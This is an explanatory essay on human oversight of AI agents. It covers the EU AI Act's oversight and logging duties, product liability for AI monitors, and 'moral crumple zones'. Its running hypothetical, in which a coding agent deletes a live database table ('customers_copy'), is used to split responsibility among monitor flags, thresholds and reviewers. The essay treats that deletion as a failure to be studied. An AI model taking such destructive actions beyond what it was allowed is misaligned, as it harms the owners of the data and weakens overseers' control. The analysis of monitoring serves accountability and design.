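The European Union has written human oversight into law in Article 14 of its AI Act, which covers *high-risk* systems. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
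- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

The second requirement is probably the weakest, since teaching flight crews about automation bias did not help them catch what the automated system missed. The power to reverse an output is more useful, but only if the reviewer has the time and information to use it.

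Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These include some of the uses in which a false match could do the most harm. Even where the requirement applies, two people who both start from the machine's match may make the same mistake.

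Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Most systems already on the market before the relevant date will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

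A coding agent that tidies a company's database would probably not count as high-risk under the European Commission's *AI Act*. The listed uses include safety components of critical infrastructure, exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring, but not general software work. A monitor for an agent that runs a transport network could count as high-risk. Under the 2026 amendments, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, which fairly describes such a monitor.

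### Product liability

The EU's new product liability rules determine who pays for some kinds of harm when oversight fails, a question Article 14 does not address. They apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software counts as a product, whether it runs on a customer's computer or in the cloud. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

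Several of the Directive's provisions fit AI monitors closely. When a court assesses a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", such as a smoke alarm, it must take into account any failure to prevent that damage. A single missed command would not automatically make a monitor defective, because the test is how much safety the public is entitled to expect. The existence of a better monitor would not by itself make it defective either. A court would have to decide how many misses are too many, and makers cannot yet know what that number will be.

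If both the agent and the monitor are defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either maker, and the makers can then settle their shares. A third party's mistake does not reduce what a maker owes the injured person, so the maker of a defective agent would still be liable in full if a careless reviewer at another company contributed to the harm. The maker's liability can be reduced only if the injured person, or someone that person is responsible for, was also at fault.

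The Directive also limits how far a maker can rely on warnings. Listing every possible danger does not make a defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes lapses in concentration. So if an agent depends on a person reading hundreds of approval prompts, its maker might find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected the person to stop reading.

However, the Directive would not help the company that lost `customers_copy`. It compensates only natural persons, for death or injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use professionally. If an agent on someone's home computer deleted the only copies of their family photographs, they might have a claim. A company that lost its customer list would have to rely on its contract with the supplier or on other national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves losses caused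 by an AI agent with the client, and that the Directive does not cover such financial losses.

Each country also has to put the Directive into its own law. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December, five days before the deadline, that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough.

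### The reviewer as a "moral crumple zone"

A person who formally approves an AI's actions is an easy target for blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage, and argued that people may hold a human operator responsible for something the operator had little power to control. In a car, the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

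In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. In his view, the policies give a false sense of security and make it easier for agencies and suppliers to avoid answering for faulty algorithms. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case before the agency would be allowed to go ahead.

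Approval prompts on coding agents show why this criticism matters. Paid testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands when no flag was shown. A company that knows this and still requires a developer to approve every command gains little safety, but it can hold the developer responsible when something goes wrong.

Companies can also formally satisfy an oversight rule without overseeing the system effectively. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, writes that teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. The people on the chart may also lack the information they need. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes recruitment software built on another company's language model. The firm that builds the software is responsible for its final compliance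 with the AI Act, but may be unable to get the technical details it needs from the model's maker. The employer then has even less information with which to oversee the software.

There are still good reasons to name a person. Someone harmed by a decision needs to be able to *contest* it, which means asking for reasons and getting a reply from somebody who can change the outcome. If an agent deletes another team's table, that team needs a colleague who can restore it and change the rule, not just a notice that the monitor approved the command. Naming a person may also make decisions more careful, although the tennis umpires' response to machine checks suggests that such pressure can change which mistakes people make as well as how many.

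The criticism and the reply are compatible if the organisation separates the person who handles a complaint from the party that bears the loss. A named manager can reopen a decision and explain it without taking the blame for a badly designed monitor. The reviewer should be blamed only for a decision that was really theirs. This requires at least enough information and time to judge the command, and the freedom to disagree with the monitor without being punished. If any of these was missing, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the job.

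### Who answers for `customers_copy`

Suppose the database table was live and the agent deleted it. Who decided, and so who should answer, depends heavily on what the monitor's flag was supposed to do. The accompanying table gives a suggested division of responsibility.

| | Blocking flag | Advisory flag | Suppressed flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The person who overruled it | The reviewer, or the organisation if a default rule applied | The organisation, through its threshold |
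| Who mainly answers | That person, if they could check the table; otherwise the organisation | The reviewer for carelessness; the organisation for a poor display or too little time | The organisation; the monitor's maker if the score was badly wrong |
| What to log | The rule behind the block, and the exact words of the approval that set it aside | What the screen showed, what the reviewer opened, and the reviewer's reason | The score, the threshold at the time, and who approved that threshold |

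With a *blocking flag*, the deletion can go ahead only if someone overrules the monitor. Because Claude Code does not accept a vague approval, the log would show whether the developer had knowingly approved deleting `customers_copy`. If the developer does not overrule the block and the table turns out to be unneeded, the organisation answers for the delay, because it chose to block such commands without asking anyone first.

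With an *advisory flag*, the reviewer makes the decision, but the organisation decides what the reviewer sees. If the screen showed that `billing_export` had read the table yesterday and the developer deleted it anyway, the developer has to justify the deletion. If the screen showed only the command and a warning, the organisation could have added the missing fact with a simple database query. If nobody responds to the flag and the command runs after a time limit, the organisation answers for the time limit, because no reviewer made a decision.

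With a *suppressed flag*, the developer never had a chance to object. In the earlier example, the deletion scored 0.2, below the display threshold of 0.5. If the score was calibrated, the command had a 20 percent chance of being harmful. With a loss of 1 for blocking a harmless command and 50 for running a harmful one, the expected loss was 10 for letting it run and 0.8 for blocking it. The threshold was far too high, and the organisation could have worked this out before the accident.

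A good threshold can still lead to a bad result. If the score had been 0.003, or 0.3 percent, it would have been below the 0.4 percent at which review became worthwhile in the earlier example. Suppressing the flag would then have been the right policy, even though the table was lost. The organisation should therefore defend or change its threshold based on all the flags it suppressed, including a random sample that people have investigated.

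A senior person who can change the agent's permissions or pay for more reviewers should approve the threshold, because the right threshold depends on both. That person should also record the date, the costs assumed and the error rates relied on. The maker of the monitor answers for the scores, because even a sensible threshold will fail if a command with a true risk of 60 percent regularly scores 0.2. The maker also answers for any threshold it doesn't let customers change.

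Companies may be tempted not to keep suppressed flags. After an accident, a log entry with a score of 0.2 looks like a warning that the company ignored, and the mock jurors were harsh on a radiologist who had missed something the AI had flagged. But the complete log would also show how many similar flags had been false, and that kind of information softened the jurors' judgement in the brain bleed case. Under the Directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, or if the product lacks a means of logging that the law requires. The defendant can challenge this presumption.

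The log should connect each step to the next. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call this *decision–action lineage*, an auditable chain from the source data through the recommendation and the decision to the action and its effects. For `customers_copy`, the chain would start with the developer's request and the agent's searches. It would then include exactly what the monitor received and which version of the monitor and its rules was running. Without those two details, nobody could tell later whether the monitor had misjudged the command or lacked the information it needed.

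Article 26's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. If nobody notices for seven months that the table was deleted, the record of who approved the deletion could already be gone. Under the Directive, an injured person has three years to start a claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market. Keeping every transcript for that long would be expensive and could expose private data, but an organisation could keep records of permanent deletions and overruled flags longer than the rest.
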